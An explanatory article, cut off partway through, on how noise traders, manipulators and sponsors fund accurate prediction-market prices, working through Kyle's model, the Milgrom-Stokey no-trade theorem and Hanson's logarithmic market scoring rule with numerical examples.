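# Why subsidies and traders' errors can make prediction markets accurate, and what the record shows

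## What a prediction market is and who has to lose money in it

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on whether a future event will happen. The usual contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who buys a contract on a candidate's victory for 60 cents makes 40 cents if the candidate wins and loses the 60 cents otherwise. Once the outcome is clear, the operator rules on it, a step called settlement, and pays whoever holds the winning side. *The Wisdom of the Crowds* (Lux and Sapozhnikov, 2026) dates the practice back to the early sixteenth century, when people bet on who would succeed the pope.

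Economists and forecasters are interested in the price, which works as a running probability for the event and is free for anyone to read. For the price to be accurate, somebody has to find information and trade on it, which takes time and money. Every dollar one trader makes comes from another trader or from a sponsor, so an accurate price requires someone to lose money, and it is not obvious why anyone would do so willingly.

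### From a price to a probability

Suppose the contract costs 60 cents and a trader thinks the event has a 70% chance of happening. The trader expects the contract to pay 70 cents on average, for an expected profit of 10 cents, and so buys it, which pushes the price up. Another trader, who puts the chance at 50%, takes the opposite side, in effect paying 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event does not happen. This trade pushes the price down. The price settles where the two sides balance, and people read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance.

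That reading is only approximate. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out what a price reveals about opinion in a simple case where traders care only about their expected winnings and their budgets are unrelated to their beliefs. At a price of 75 cents, each pair of opposite contracts takes 75 cents from the "yes" side and 25 cents from the "no" side, so three quarters of the money must be on "yes". Since budgets are unrelated to beliefs, three quarters of the traders put the chance above 75%. The average opinion of all the traders could still be anything from about 56% to about 94%. For a price *p*, Manski's range runs from *p*² to 2*p* − *p*², which is widest at 50 cents and narrow near zero or a dollar.

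If traders with bigger budgets hold different beliefs from the rest, the price will be closer to their beliefs than a simple average across all traders would be. Whether that is good or bad depends on who has the money and why they are trading.

### Order books and automated market makers

Large exchanges mostly match traders through an order book, a list of standing offers. Traders can post a limit order, which is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price or better, or use a market order to accept the best standing offer. If the best offer to buy is 58 cents and the best offer to sell is 61, the gap of 3 cents is called the spread. Market makers, which are people, firms or programs that stand ready to both buy and sell, try to earn the spread by buying at 58 and selling at 61. They don't need a view on the event.

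On an obscure question, though, the order book may be empty, which leaves no useful price. An automated market maker is a program that solves this by always quoting a price, which it moves by a fixed formula after each trade. Somebody has to fund the program, which tends to lose money to anyone who has better information than its last quote reflects. The best-known formula, the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), caps that loss. In either kind of market, traders want liquidity, meaning that they can trade a lot before the price moves by a given amount.

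### The platforms

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of sites. The University of Iowa opened the Iowa Electronic Markets in 1988 for teaching and research, with small real-money stakes, mainly on elections. TradeSports and its sister site Intrade were commercial exchanges for contracts on sport, politics and news. In late 2002, TradeSports listed contracts on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power. PredictIt is a US political market that, for most of its history, limited each person to $850 per contract. Kalshi, which opened in 2021, is an exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator. Polymarket, which opened in 2020, settles its contracts on a blockchain. Its main exchange is now offshore, but it also runs a regulated US platform.

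Those all use real money. Manifold uses play money, a site currency that users cannot cash out. Metaculus often appears in the same lists, but it is a prediction poll, not a market. Its users state probabilities, which the site scores and combines by formula, and they do not trade with each other.

Kalshi and Polymarket are now far larger than any earlier prediction market. Everything-PR's *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026) puts October 2026 volume at $98 billion for Kalshi and $15 billion for Polymarket. The Polymarket figure seems to leave out its international site, since EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026) gives $14.77 billion for the US platform alone. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) reports that the venture firm a16z crypto put the whole industry's volume that month at $123.6 billion, more than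 in 2024 and 2025 combined.

These totals are much bigger than the sums people risk, because they count the dollar a contract might pay, not the price somebody paid for it. On one Saturday in September 2026, Kalshi's volume was $3.01 billion. Tupikova (2026), in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday*, reported that long-shot parlays, which pay only if several things all happen, made up 38% of that volume on stakes of $4.1 million. That is about a third of a cent staked per dollar of parlay volume.

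Little of the trading is on questions that a government or a company would want forecast. Sports contracts and combinations made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before November 20, 2026, while finance and economics together made up less than 1%, according to data cited in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026). Elections are also a modest share. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counted $2.7 billion in trading on the US midterms across both platforms, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections.

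### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of how accurate these prices are is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose a market puts 80% on each of ten events and eight of them happen. Those eight each add a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04, and the other two each add 0.8² = 0.64, for a total of 1.60. Dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.16. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen, and it is perfect in this sample because 80% of the events happened.

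Suppose a rival put 90% on the eight events that happened and 10% on the two that did not. Every gap is 0.1, so the Brier score is 0.01, which is far better. Yet the rival's calibration is slightly worse, because the events it rated at 90% happened every time. A forecaster can be well calibrated just by knowing the base rate, but telling the likely events from the unlikely ones takes information that somebody has to pay for.

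### Why sensible people should refuse to trade

Contracts come in opposite pairs, and each pair pays out exactly the dollar that the two buyers put in, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Holders of event contracts therefore can't all come out ahead, as shareholders in a profitable company can. After fees, they lose money as a group. Tupikova reported that Kalshi took $18.2 million in fees on that same September Saturday.

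If everyone in the market trades only for profit, each trader should ask why the other person is so keen, because a willing counterparty is itself a sign that the bet is a bad one. The economists Milgrom and Stokey (1982) formalized this reasoning in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. They proved that if traders have no reason left to trade except the hope of winning, agree on how to interpret evidence, and dislike risk at least a little, private information cannot get them to trade at all.

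In their small example, Ann is considering an even-money $1 bet that an event will happen, and Bob would take the other side. The evidence can be in one of five states, and neither Ann nor Bob can fully tell which.

| State | How often it arises | Chance of the event | What Ann can tell | What Bob can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 80% | A or B | A |
| B | 20% | 25% | A or B | B or C |
| C | 10% | 50% | C or D | B or C |
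| D | 20% | 75% | C or D | D or E |
| E | 25% | 20% | E | D or E |

Suppose the true state is C. Ann knows that it is C or D, which gives the event a two-thirds chance, so she wants to bet on it. Bob knows that it is B or C, which gives the event only a one-third chance, so he wants to bet against it. If they are naive, they make the bet.

But each can work out what the other would do in the other states. In state A, Bob knows that the event is likely and refuses. So if Ann knows "A or B" and Bob is willing to bet, the state must be B, where she would probably lose, and she should refuse. By the same reasoning, starting from state E, Bob should refuse whenever he knows "D or E". In state C, Ann knows "C or D", and Bob's willingness to bet rules out D. The state must therefore be C, where the bet is a coin toss. Bob reaches the same conclusion from Ann's willingness. Neither has an edge, so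 if they mind risk even slightly, both refuse.

The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian who would not join a club that would have him. It assumes that both traders are willing to trade, that each knows the other is willing, that each knows the other knows this, and so on. Real people rarely reason this far. Still, they do seem to avoid trading in a similar way when it is obvious that some people have inside information. *Prediction Markets "Fail" To Mooch*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz as saying that markets on the next US Supreme Court nominee have routinely failed because most traders know that only a few people have any real idea of the president's choice.

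### Why nobody would do the research

In Milgrom and Stokey's model, a market can have a good price even without trades. When news reaches some traders, the price can jump to reflect it without any contract changing hands. But the traders who had the news earn nothing from it, so they have no profit to cover any cost of finding it.

Grossman and Stiglitz set out this problem in 1980 in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. If the price already contained everything that informed traders know, each of them could stop paying for research, read the price and do just as well. But if they all stopped, the price would contain none of that information, and a single trader could profit by doing some research. Neither situation can last, so a price cannot fully reflect information that is costly to obtain.

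Their solution is noise, meaning price movements unrelated to information. In their model the noise comes from random changes in the supply of the asset, and without it trade would stop. An uninformed trader who sees the price rise can't tell whether somebody has learned something or supply has changed, so traders who did research keep part of their advantage and can recover the cost of the research. Traders keep paying for information until the gain from it just covers the expense.

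For a fixed number of informed traders, more noise makes the price less informative. But more noise also makes research more profitable, which brings in more informed traders. In the example that Grossman and Stiglitz solved in full, some noise is necessary, but the two effects of adding more cancel exactly, leaving the price as informative as before.

### Who pays

Random supply is a mathematical convenience, and later economists replaced it with people. Kyle (1985), for instance, assumed a group who trade at random. Such people are usually called noise traders. Their trades carry no information about the outcome, whether they trade out of error or loyalty, for fun, or to hedge. Dow and Gorton (2006), in *Noise Traders*, described their losses as the subsidy that pays for producing information. They also acknowledged that it was still an open question who noise traders are and how they keep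 going while losing money.

In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum and an investor in Polymarket, sorted prediction market participants into "smart traders" and "money losers", according to The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* (2026). Digital Money Box's *Vitalik Warns Prediction Markets Are 'Cursed,' Pushes Hedging to Replace Fiat* lists his three classes of losers as naive traders, information buyers and hedgers.

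Information buyers are sponsors who accept a loss to get a forecast, typically by funding an automated market maker that better-informed people can win money from. Hanson has long argued that this is the interesting case. In his account, noise traders subsidise a market for free, for reasons of their own, but if a question doesn't attract them, whoever wants the answer can still pay for it. He contrasted Intrade, where traders answered questions largely for their own amusement, with companies' internal markets, where the firm pays for the market maker and for its employees' time.

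Hedgers lose money on average, as people who buy fire insurance do. A company that a new regulation would hurt can buy contracts that pay if the regulation passes, and may willingly give up a few cents on the dollar for the protection. Chernikova described a trade in April 2026 in which an environmental hedge fund hedged with a Kalshi contract tied to California's auction of carbon allowances. The broker who arranged it has since arranged others, typically for $100,000 to $250,000, which is tiny compared with Kalshi's total trading. Buterin sees one obstacle to such hedging in the fact that most big prediction markets pay no interest on the money tied up in a contract.

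That leaves the mistaken traders, who at present seem to bear most of the losses. Buterin thinks they do, and that it is unhealthy for platforms to depend on them. A study cited in The Defiant's *Vitalik Calls Out Prediction Markets* found that roughly 70% of Polymarket traders lose money. Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) puts ordinary users' losses on Kalshi at half a billion dollars and finds that most participants end up trading against professionals.

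Kalshi reports that institutional trading on its platform, excluding market makers, rose from $622.7 million in April 2026 to $26.3 billion in October. Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth College, told Chernikova that one group of these institutions makes its money by betting against small traders' habits, such as paying too much for long shots.

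## The case that mistaken traders pay for accurate prices

If ordinary users lose half a billion dollars on an exchange, some of that money may at least pay for research that makes prices more accurate. The amount of research depends on how much a trader can earn from information the price doesn't yet reflect, and the benefit to everyone else depends on how much of that information then reaches the price. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, built the model economists still use to calculate both amounts. Its simplest version has a single round of trading.

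### One informed trader

A contract starts at a price of *p*₀, say 50 cents, which is everybody's best estimate before anyone does research. Research would produce a better estimate, *v*. Kyle assumed that *v* follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on *p*₀, with variance *S*. Research therefore tends to move the estimate by roughly the standard deviation, √*S*. If √*S* is 20 cents, *v* lies within 20 cents of the starting price about two-thirds of the time.

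Noise traders place a net order of *z* contracts, where a negative number means selling. The order averages zero, has a standard deviation of *u*, and is independent of *v*. One informed trader, who has done the research and knows *v*, orders *x* contracts without seeing *z*. A market maker sees only the total, *x* + *z*, sets the price at the expected value of *v* given that total, and takes the other side of every order. Competition from other market makers keeps the market maker's expected profit at zero.

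Jiang (2025) notes in *Module 1*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, that no one would trade without the noise traders, for much the same reason that Ann and Bob refuse to bet.

Kyle solved the model by supposing that the price rises by a fixed amount, λ, for each contract in the total order:

*p* = *p*₀ + λ(*x* + *z*)

The informed trader expects *z* to be zero on average, so the expected profit on an order of *x* contracts is

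*x*(*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*)

A larger order earns the margin on more contracts but also shrinks the margin. The order that maximizes expected profit is *x* = (*v* − *p*₀)/(2λ), which on average moves the price halfway from *p*₀ to *v*.

The market maker has to choose λ so that the price is right on average. Write the informed trader's order as β(*v* − *p*₀), where β = 1/(2λ). The total order then has variance β²*S* + *u*², and only the first part of that comes from information. The usual regression formula for estimating one normal variable from another gives

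λ = β*S* / (β²*S* + *u*²)

Putting β = 1/(2λ) into this and solving gives λ = √*S*/(2*u*) and β = *u*/√*S*.

The informed trader's expected profit for a given *v* is (*v* − *p*₀)²/(4λ). Averaged over all values of *v*, this is *S*/(4λ), or ½*u*√*S*. The variance remaining after people see the price is *S* − λβ*S*. Since λβ is one half whatever *u* is, half of the original variance remains.

If √*S* = $0.20 and *u* = 5,000 contracts, the price moves by one cent for every 500 contracts. An informed trader who learns from research that the contract is worth 70 cents buys 5,000, expecting to pay 60 cents each and make $500, which is also the average profit over all values of *v*. If *u* doubles to 10,000, it takes 1,000 contracts to move the price by a cent, so the informed trader buys 10,000, still expecting to pay 60 cents each but now to make $1,000. The price is as accurate as before. The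 extra noise alone would make it less accurate, but it also hides the informed trader's buying, and the larger informed order offsets the noise.

The noise traders fund the informed trader's profit. Their buying raises the price they pay and their selling lowers the price they receive, which costs them λ*u*² on average. With Kyle's λ, this equals ½*u*√*S*, exactly what the informed trader earns on average.

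Kyle showed that this is the only equilibrium in which both rules are straight lines, but left open whether there were others. Monteiro and Tourky (2026), in *The One-Period Kyle Model Has One Equilibrium*, proved that there are none. They also proved that no strategy the informed trader might use would make the noise traders lose more than they do in this equilibrium, provided that the market maker prices the orders correctly.

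### Several informed traders

With one informed trader, more noise raises that trader's profit but does not make the price more accurate. More noise can improve accuracy only if the higher profit attracts competitors.

Suppose that *N* traders all know *v*. Each now has to allow for the others' orders as well, and the best order becomes β(*v* − *p*₀) with β = 1/(λ(*N* + 1)). Together they move the price *N*/(*N* + 1) of the way to *v*, where a lone trader would have stopped halfway. Solving for λ as before, but with all their orders in the total, gives two results:

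- Each informed trader's expected profit is *u*√*S* / ((*N* + 1)√*N*).
- The variance that remains is *S*/(*N* + 1).

Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, reached both as a special case of a more general model.

To see how noise can improve accuracy, suppose research costs each trader $250, √*S* is still $0.20, and traders keep entering as long as the next one can cover the cost.

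| Noise, *u* (contracts) | Informed traders who enter | Gross profit of each | Gross profit of each if one more entered | Variance remaining | Noise traders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | n/a | $200 | all | $0 |
| 5,000 | 1 | $500 | $236 | 1/2 | $500 |
| 10,000 | 3 | $289 | $200 | 1/4 | $866 |
| 20,000 | 5 | $298 | $233 | 1/6 | $1,491 |

At 2,000 contracts, a lone researcher would spend $250 to earn $200, so nobody enters. The market maker knows that the orders carry no information and leaves the price at 50 cents, so the noise traders lose nothing. At 20,000 contracts, the noise traders lose $1,491. Of that, $1,250 covers the informed traders' research costs, and they keep the remaining $241.

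Accuracy gets steadily more expensive. Cutting the remaining variance to a tenth takes nine informed traders, which requires noise of 37,500 contracts and a loss of $2,250.

Paying nine people to find out the same thing improves the price because they compete, though it is wasteful in the sense that the last eight add no knowledge. A lone trader holds back to avoid moving the price against themselves, but one with rivals would lose profit to them by holding back.

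In practice, people who research the same question find out different things. In Dridi and Germain's general model, each trader gets a separate signal with its own error. Suppose that the error has the same variance as *v* itself and that a signal still costs $250. With noise of 5,000 contracts, one trader enters and three quarters of the variance remains. At 10,000, three enter and half remains, and at 20,000, six enter and a third remains. More noise still makes the price more accurate, though it starts out less accurate. A sixth trader can enter because traders with different errors compete less fiercely. Dridi and Germain found that with at least four informed traders, a moderate error in their signals raises the profit of every one of them.

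These results are more favorable to noise than Grossman and Stiglitz's example, where extra noise leaves price accuracy unchanged. The traders in that example dislike risk and are each too small to move the price, so only risk limits their bets. At any given level of price accuracy, more noise doesn't make information worth more to them. Kyle's informed trader doesn't mind risk and limits his bets only because large orders move the price. With more noise, an order of the same size moves the price less, so information becomes more valuable and more people buy it.

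### More than one round

A lone informed trader leaves half of the variance unresolved partly because the model assumes that everybody trades only once. Kyle also solved a version with continuous trading, in which the informed trader places orders gradually. The price then absorbs information at a constant rate and reflects all of it by the end. The trader also earns twice as much. *The Value of Information* (2026) gives the profit as the full product *u*√*S*, where *u* now measures noise orders over the whole trading period.

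In the worked example, a lone researcher could then earn $400 in a market with noise of only 2,000 contracts, enough to cover the $250. So a market that stays open for months may need much less noise than the table suggests. But the price improves slowly. Halfway through the period, half of the variance remains, so someone who needs a forecast then is no better off than in the one-round market. Informed traders reveal their information sooner when they know they have rivals.

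### When the contract pays a dollar or nothing

A normal distribution has no limits, while an event contract can't be worth less than zero or more than a dollar. With a √*S* of 20 cents, only about 1% of the distribution falls outside these limits if the starting price is 50 cents, but 31% falls below zero if the starting price is 10 cents. The numbers above are therefore reasonable for a close election but poor for a long shot.

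Long shots also offer less to researchers, because research can rarely move a 2-cent contract very far. If √*S* is one cent, noise must reach 50,000 contracts before even one trader can recover $250 in a single round. If √*S* is 20 cents, 2,500 contracts are enough.

The fit is even worse when the informed trader knows the outcome itself, perhaps from seeing an announcement early. The value is then either zero or a dollar. Cho and El Karoui (2000), in *Insider Trading and Nonlinear Equilibria*, solved Kyle's model for any distribution of values and concluded that a straight-line price rule might work for small orders but hardly for large ones. With two possible values, each contract bought multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so the price follows an S-shaped curve that flattens as it nears zero or a dollar.

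Kyle's main conclusions hold up well if the starting price is 50 cents. The informed trader orders exactly *u* contracts and expects to make about 22 cents on each, or 0.22*u* dollars in total, compared with 0.25*u* if the contract's value were normally distributed with the same variance. About 45% of the variance remains, again whatever *u* is.

Glosten and Milgrom's 1985 model suits event contracts better and looks more like an order book. *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009) presents a simple version. Traders arrive one at a time and trade one contract each, at prices the market maker has already posted. Suppose the event has a 50% chance, one arrival in ten knows the outcome, and the other nine buy, sell or walk away with equal probability. Then 40% of arrivals buy if the event is going to happen, and 30% buy if it isn't. A purchase therefore raises the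 estimated chance of the event to four in seven, so the market maker sells at 57 cents and, by the same reasoning, buys at 43.

Of every 100 arrivals, the 10 informed traders take about 43 cents each from the market maker. About 60 of the 90 noise traders trade, and they lose about 7 cents each. Both totals are $4.29, so the market maker breaks even, and the spread transfers the noise traders' losses to the informed traders. After each trade, the market maker updates its estimate and posts new prices around it, and over many trades the prices approach the true value. A larger share of informed traders widens the spread at first but also helps the market maker learn faster.

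### Errors that other traders can predict

We have assumed so far that noise traders' orders average zero. Real errors often favor one side, for instance when one candidate's supporters are more eager to bet than the other's.

Suppose everyone knows that noise traders will, on average, buy 3,000 contracts more than they sell. The market maker subtracts 3,000 from the total order before drawing any conclusion from it, so the price is the same as if the average were zero. Noise traders therefore pay a fair price, on average, for the predictable 3,000 contracts, and informed traders gain nothing from those purchases. Informed traders can fund their research only from the money noise traders lose on the unpredictable part of their trading.

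In this model, a crowd of mistaken traders whose trades are completely predictable neither harms the price's accuracy nor improves it. That weakens the common argument that any crowd of enthusiasts is good for the price. A thousand loyal fans who always buy the same amount help a forecaster less than a few hundred people whose trades nobody can predict.

The market maker also has to subtract the right amount. In the market with noise of 10,000 contracts and three informed traders, if the market maker allows for 3,000 contracts of loyal buying and the true average is 8,000, the other 5,000 push the price up by about 4 cents. Somebody with enough money also has to take the other side, which traders may be unable or unwilling to do. Zitzewitz observes that some institutions on Kalshi profit from small traders' taste for long shots. This suggests that prices there don't fully correct for that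 taste, because betting against it would earn nothing if they did.

### Manipulators

A manipulator is a trader who wants the price to be high or low and will lose money to move it. Discussing proposed markets on climate change, the commentator Matt Yglesias argued that polluters have so much at stake in clean energy legislation that they could easily find it worthwhile to lose money in a prediction market if that undercut support for a bill. Hanson replied in *Rah Price Manipulators*, on Overcoming Bias, that manipulators with big money would be good for such a market.

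Hanson had given the reasoning earlier, in a chapter of *Information Markets* (edited by Hahn and Tetlock, 2006). To other traders, a manipulator is another noise trader. They can't see how strongly the manipulator wants to push the price, or in which direction, but they can allow for the bias they expect on average. When they expect more noise, they bet more on what they already know, and then they put more effort into gathering information.

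Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, worked this out in a model based on Kyle's. Their manipulator values trading profits but also wants the price to be close to a target, with a penalty proportional to the square of the gap. The other traders are uncertain about the target. Its average has no effect on the price, for the same reason that a known bias has none. A higher variance makes the target harder to guess, which can make the price more accurate on average because being informed becomes more profitable. The first version of the paper, Hanson and Oprea (2004), made the same argument under a more strongly worded title, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*.

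The worked example gives a rough idea of a manipulator's effect if the manipulator's order is treated as extra noise, although in Hanson and Oprea's model the order also depends on how easily the price moves. The market starts with three informed traders and noise with a standard deviation of 10,000 contracts. A manipulator then joins, whose order could go either way and has a standard deviation of 17,300 contracts. Because variances add, the combined noise has a standard deviation of 20,000 contracts. Two more informed traders enter, and the remaining variance falls from a quarter to a sixth.

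The manipulator bears three quarters of the $1,491 in losses. The original noise traders' expected loss falls from $866 to about $373 because the market is now deeper, so their orders move the price less.

A manipulator can still move the price on a particular day. Hanson's reply to Yglesias depends on separating two effects, which economists call *ex post* and *ex ante*. *Ex post*, with everyone else's actions already fixed, buying raises the price. In the example, a purchase of 17,300 contracts raises it by about 6.5 cents and misleads people who read the price that day by that much. *Ex ante*, before anyone knows what the manipulator wants or what the others will find out, the price is closer to the truth on average than it would have been without the manipulator.

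The *ex ante* claim depends on the other traders anticipating possible manipulation. If they don't, there are still three informed traders, and the price still responds as if noise were 10,000 contracts. The same purchase then moves the price by 15 cents. Averaged over the manipulator's possible orders, the squared error rises from a quarter of the original variance to about four fifths, almost as bad as if nobody had done any research. The theory is therefore reassuring about markets where everyone expects interested parties to interfere, but much less so about the first attempt in a market where nobody expects it. In laboratory tests, manipulators have sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

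A reader of Hanson's post asked how an insider with real information could prove that they weren't a manipulator. In Kyle's model they can't, because the market maker moves the price by the same amount per contract for both. The insider's information therefore affects the price only to the extent that the insider is willing to buy.

Hanson also pointed out a case in which manipulation could do more harm even as it made prices more accurate on average. In a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen, the attackers might push the price down hardest before their biggest attacks. Prices would then be right more often but wrong about the events that mattered most. As a remedy, Hanson suggested having traders forecast the damage from an attack, not just whether one would occur, so that the size of the attack would be part of the prediction.

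### What the argument needs

Informed traders each need a lot of money unless there are enough of them. In the last row of the table, if the contract is worth 70 cents, each of the five informed traders buys about 8,900 contracts at an expected price of 67 cents. Each stakes nearly $6,000 for an expected gross profit of $298, with a 30% chance of losing the whole stake. A trader following the Kelly criterion, a common rule for sizing bets so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run, would put only a tenth of their money on this bet, and so would need about $60,000.

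Kyle noted that his result about noise would fail if the informed trader disliked risk. Such a trader wouldn't increase orders in proportion to the noise, so the price would become less accurate unless enough newcomers arrived to make up for it. Bayesian Investor's *Manipulating futures markets* (2004) makes this objection to Hanson's theory, calling it unrealistic to assume that traders aren't risk-averse. A reply on the same page defends the assumption for thin markets, where the amount traded is much less than any trader's wealth. That defense seems right for a contract on which people stake a few thousand dollars in total, but it is less convincing for a presidential election.

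Traders must also be free to enter the market and bet as much as they like. Position limits can stop additional noise trading from encouraging more research. Under PredictIt's old cap of $850, a trader could buy 1,700 contracts at 50 cents. If research showed that they were worth 70 cents, the most the trader could expect to make was $340, however many contracts noise traders bought or sold.

Noise traders' money can improve a forecast only if more people can obtain useful information by spending money. Research can improve a forecast of a close Senate race, but it can do little for a forecast of the next Supreme Court nominee. In the nominee market, more noise trading makes insiders' knowledge more valuable but doesn't bring in new competitors. If nobody can learn anything about the outcome in advance, as with a coin toss, *S* is zero and noise traders' money can't improve the forecast at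 all.

The economist Christoph Siemroth's model of election markets shows how prices can be accurate without a market maker's careful inference. Traders in the model may start out with systematically biased opinions, and they needn't learn anything from prices. Those with more money to invest have more reason to inform themselves, and they also move the price more. A few rich traders can therefore pull the price in the right direction even when most participants are biased. The model doesn't require everyone to understand the market, but it relies even more heavily on wealthy traders doing the research.

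All of these models except Siemroth's also require noise traders to trade on the particular question that somebody wants answered. In the one-round example, noise below 2,500 contracts is too little to pay for any research. Nothing in the theory ensures that people will make mistaken bets on a question that doesn't interest them.

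## The case that a sponsor can pay for accurate prices

A farmer wants to know how much rain her county will get this year so she can decide how much effort to put into planting. Strangers are unlikely to bet on the question, even mistakenly. In *Optimal Liquidity Provision for Decision Makers*, Tetlock and Hahn (2007) worked out what happens if she runs the market herself and covers the losses.

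### A market with only experts in it

The contract pays in proportion to rainfall, and only weather experts want to trade it. At first they know no more than the farmer. Each can pay for a signal about the coming rain, and better signals cost more. Trading works as in Kyle's model, where the price moves by a fixed amount, λ, for each contract in the total order.

A market maker who has to break even would not open this market. Kyle's market maker recovers from noise traders what it loses to informed ones, but here every order comes from an expert. Raising λ reduces the losses but never eliminates them. Without a market maker, the experts have nobody to trade against, so none of them buys a signal, and the no-trade theorem applies again.

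The farmer can accept losses because she uses the price to decide how much to plant. In the model, her expected gain from better planting equals the amount by which the price reduces the variance of her rainfall forecast. She chooses λ to balance that gain against what she expects to lose to the experts.

Her price has to underreact to the experts' orders, because a price that fully reflected their information would leave them no profit from their research. An outsider who saw it rise would therefore expect it to keep rising. The farmer knows how much the price underreacts and corrects for it before deciding what to plant.

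Suppose there is one expert, a perfect forecast is worth $1,000 to the farmer, and producing it would cost the expert $500. Research costs rise with the square of the share of variance removed, so removing half costs only $125. The farmer does best by letting the price move half as far as the expert's information warrants. The expert then spends $125 on research and expects to win $250 from the farmer. Better planting earns her $500, so she comes out $250 ahead.

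The farmer's loss is twice what the research cost, and Tetlock and Hahn show that this holds for any number of experts. Each expert trades less to avoid moving the price, as Kyle's informed trader does, and keeps the difference as profit. The farmer therefore buys less information than would be best for her and the expert together. The perfect forecast would be worth $1,000 and require $500 of research, but she would have to lose the whole $1,000 to get the expert to do that research.

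The general rule is compact. Write *V* for the value of a perfect forecast, *N* for the number of experts, and *a* for the share of the variance that one expert's signal would remove by itself, at a research cost of ½*ca*². The farmer's best choice satisfies

*a*[(*N* − 1)*a* + 1]² = *V*/(2*c*)

The best choice for everyone combined satisfies the same equation with *V*/*c* on the right. With one expert, the farmer gets half the ideal signal quality. With very many experts, the left side is close to *N*²*a*³, so halving the right side multiplies *a* by the cube root of one half, and the farmer gets about 79% of the ideal quality.

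More experts also make the market a better deal for her, because ten rough signals with independent errors cost less than one good one. With ten experts and the same costs, she expects to lose $139 and gain $572 from better planting, a net gain of $433.

A sponsor who already knows the right expert, and can tell good work from bad, should probably hire that expert instead of starting a market. If the farmer were in that position, she could buy the $125 signal for not much more than $125. But Tetlock and Hahn argue that individual contracts with experts can be too costly to write, and that some experts will reveal what they know only if they can stay anonymous. With a market, the farmer also doesn't have to work out who the experts are.

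The farmer could also leave the market making to a firm that breaks even and send that firm random orders. The firm knows how much her orders vary but not what they turn out to be. This makes her a deliberate noise trader, and the experts win her money. Because she knows her own orders, she can subtract their effect from the price. Tetlock and Hahn proved that she gets the same forecast at the same expected cost as if she made the market herself.

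So noise traders' money can substitute for a sponsor's. In a second version of the model, a stakeholder such as a competing producer trades to influence the farmer's planting, much as a manipulator would. If the farmer expects enough of this trading, relative to how much more the expert knows than she does, she pays no subsidy. Her subsidy adds most to her profit when other people trade least.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

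To choose λ, the farmer needs to know how many experts there are and what their research costs. She could also lose an unlimited amount in an extremely wet year. Hanson's LMSR caps the sponsor's loss and requires her to choose only a number, *b*, and the starting price.

*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson 2003) starts with a case where ordinary markets fail because only one person knows anything about an event, so nobody will bet with them. A scoring rule works even with a single forecaster, whom it pays according to the probability they gave to what actually happened. The logarithmic version pays *b* times the natural logarithm of that probability, plus a constant, and a forecaster maximizes their expected payment by reporting honestly. But if the sponsor asks ten forecasters, it gets ten separate answers and has to pay for all of them.

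Hanson's solution is to have people take turns with one scoring rule. Anyone can replace the current report if they agree to pay the previous person what the rule owes them. Someone who moves the probability from *p* to *r* gains *b* ln(*r*/*p*) if the event happens and *b* ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't, with negative numbers meaning losses. Because each person pays the one before, the sponsor pays only for the difference in score between the first report and the last.

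To traders, this looks like a program that sells contracts. If it has sold *y* contracts on "yes" and *n* on "no", its cost function is

*C*(*y*, *n*) = *b* ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

A trade costs the difference between *C* after it and *C* before it. The price of a "yes" contract, for a very small purchase, is

*p* = e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

Before any trades, *p* is 50 cents. The sponsor loses the most when traders push the price all the way to the correct answer. That loss is *b* ln 2, or $693 if *b* is $1,000. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the general formula for the maximum loss as *b* times the logarithm of the number of outcomes.

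The cap on the sponsor's loss depends on the opening price. A sponsor who thinks an event has a 5% chance and opens there with *b* = $1,000 could lose up to $2,996 if the event happens, but only $51 if it doesn't. If the 5% is right, the sponsor's expected loss is at most $199. Opening at 50% instead would mean paying traders to move the price to what the sponsor already believed. Hanson advises sponsors to open the market at their own beliefs, since this minimizes what they expect to pay.

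### What a trader can earn

Suppose the price is 50% and a trader believes the chance is 80%, with *b* still $1,000. Moving the price to 80% takes 1,386 contracts, which cost $916. The trader gains $470 if the event happens and loses $916 if it doesn't. At an 80% chance, the expected profit is $193.

Next, a mistaken trader sells until the price is 60%. If 80% was right, this trader's expected loss is about $92. Whoever pushes the price back to 80% risks $693 for an expected gain of the same $92. The mistaken trader therefore pays for this second round of checking, and the sponsor's total expected loss is still $193, as it was before these two trades.

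For a trader who believes *r* when the price is *p*, the expected profit from moving the price to *r* is

*b*[*r* ln(*r*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*))]

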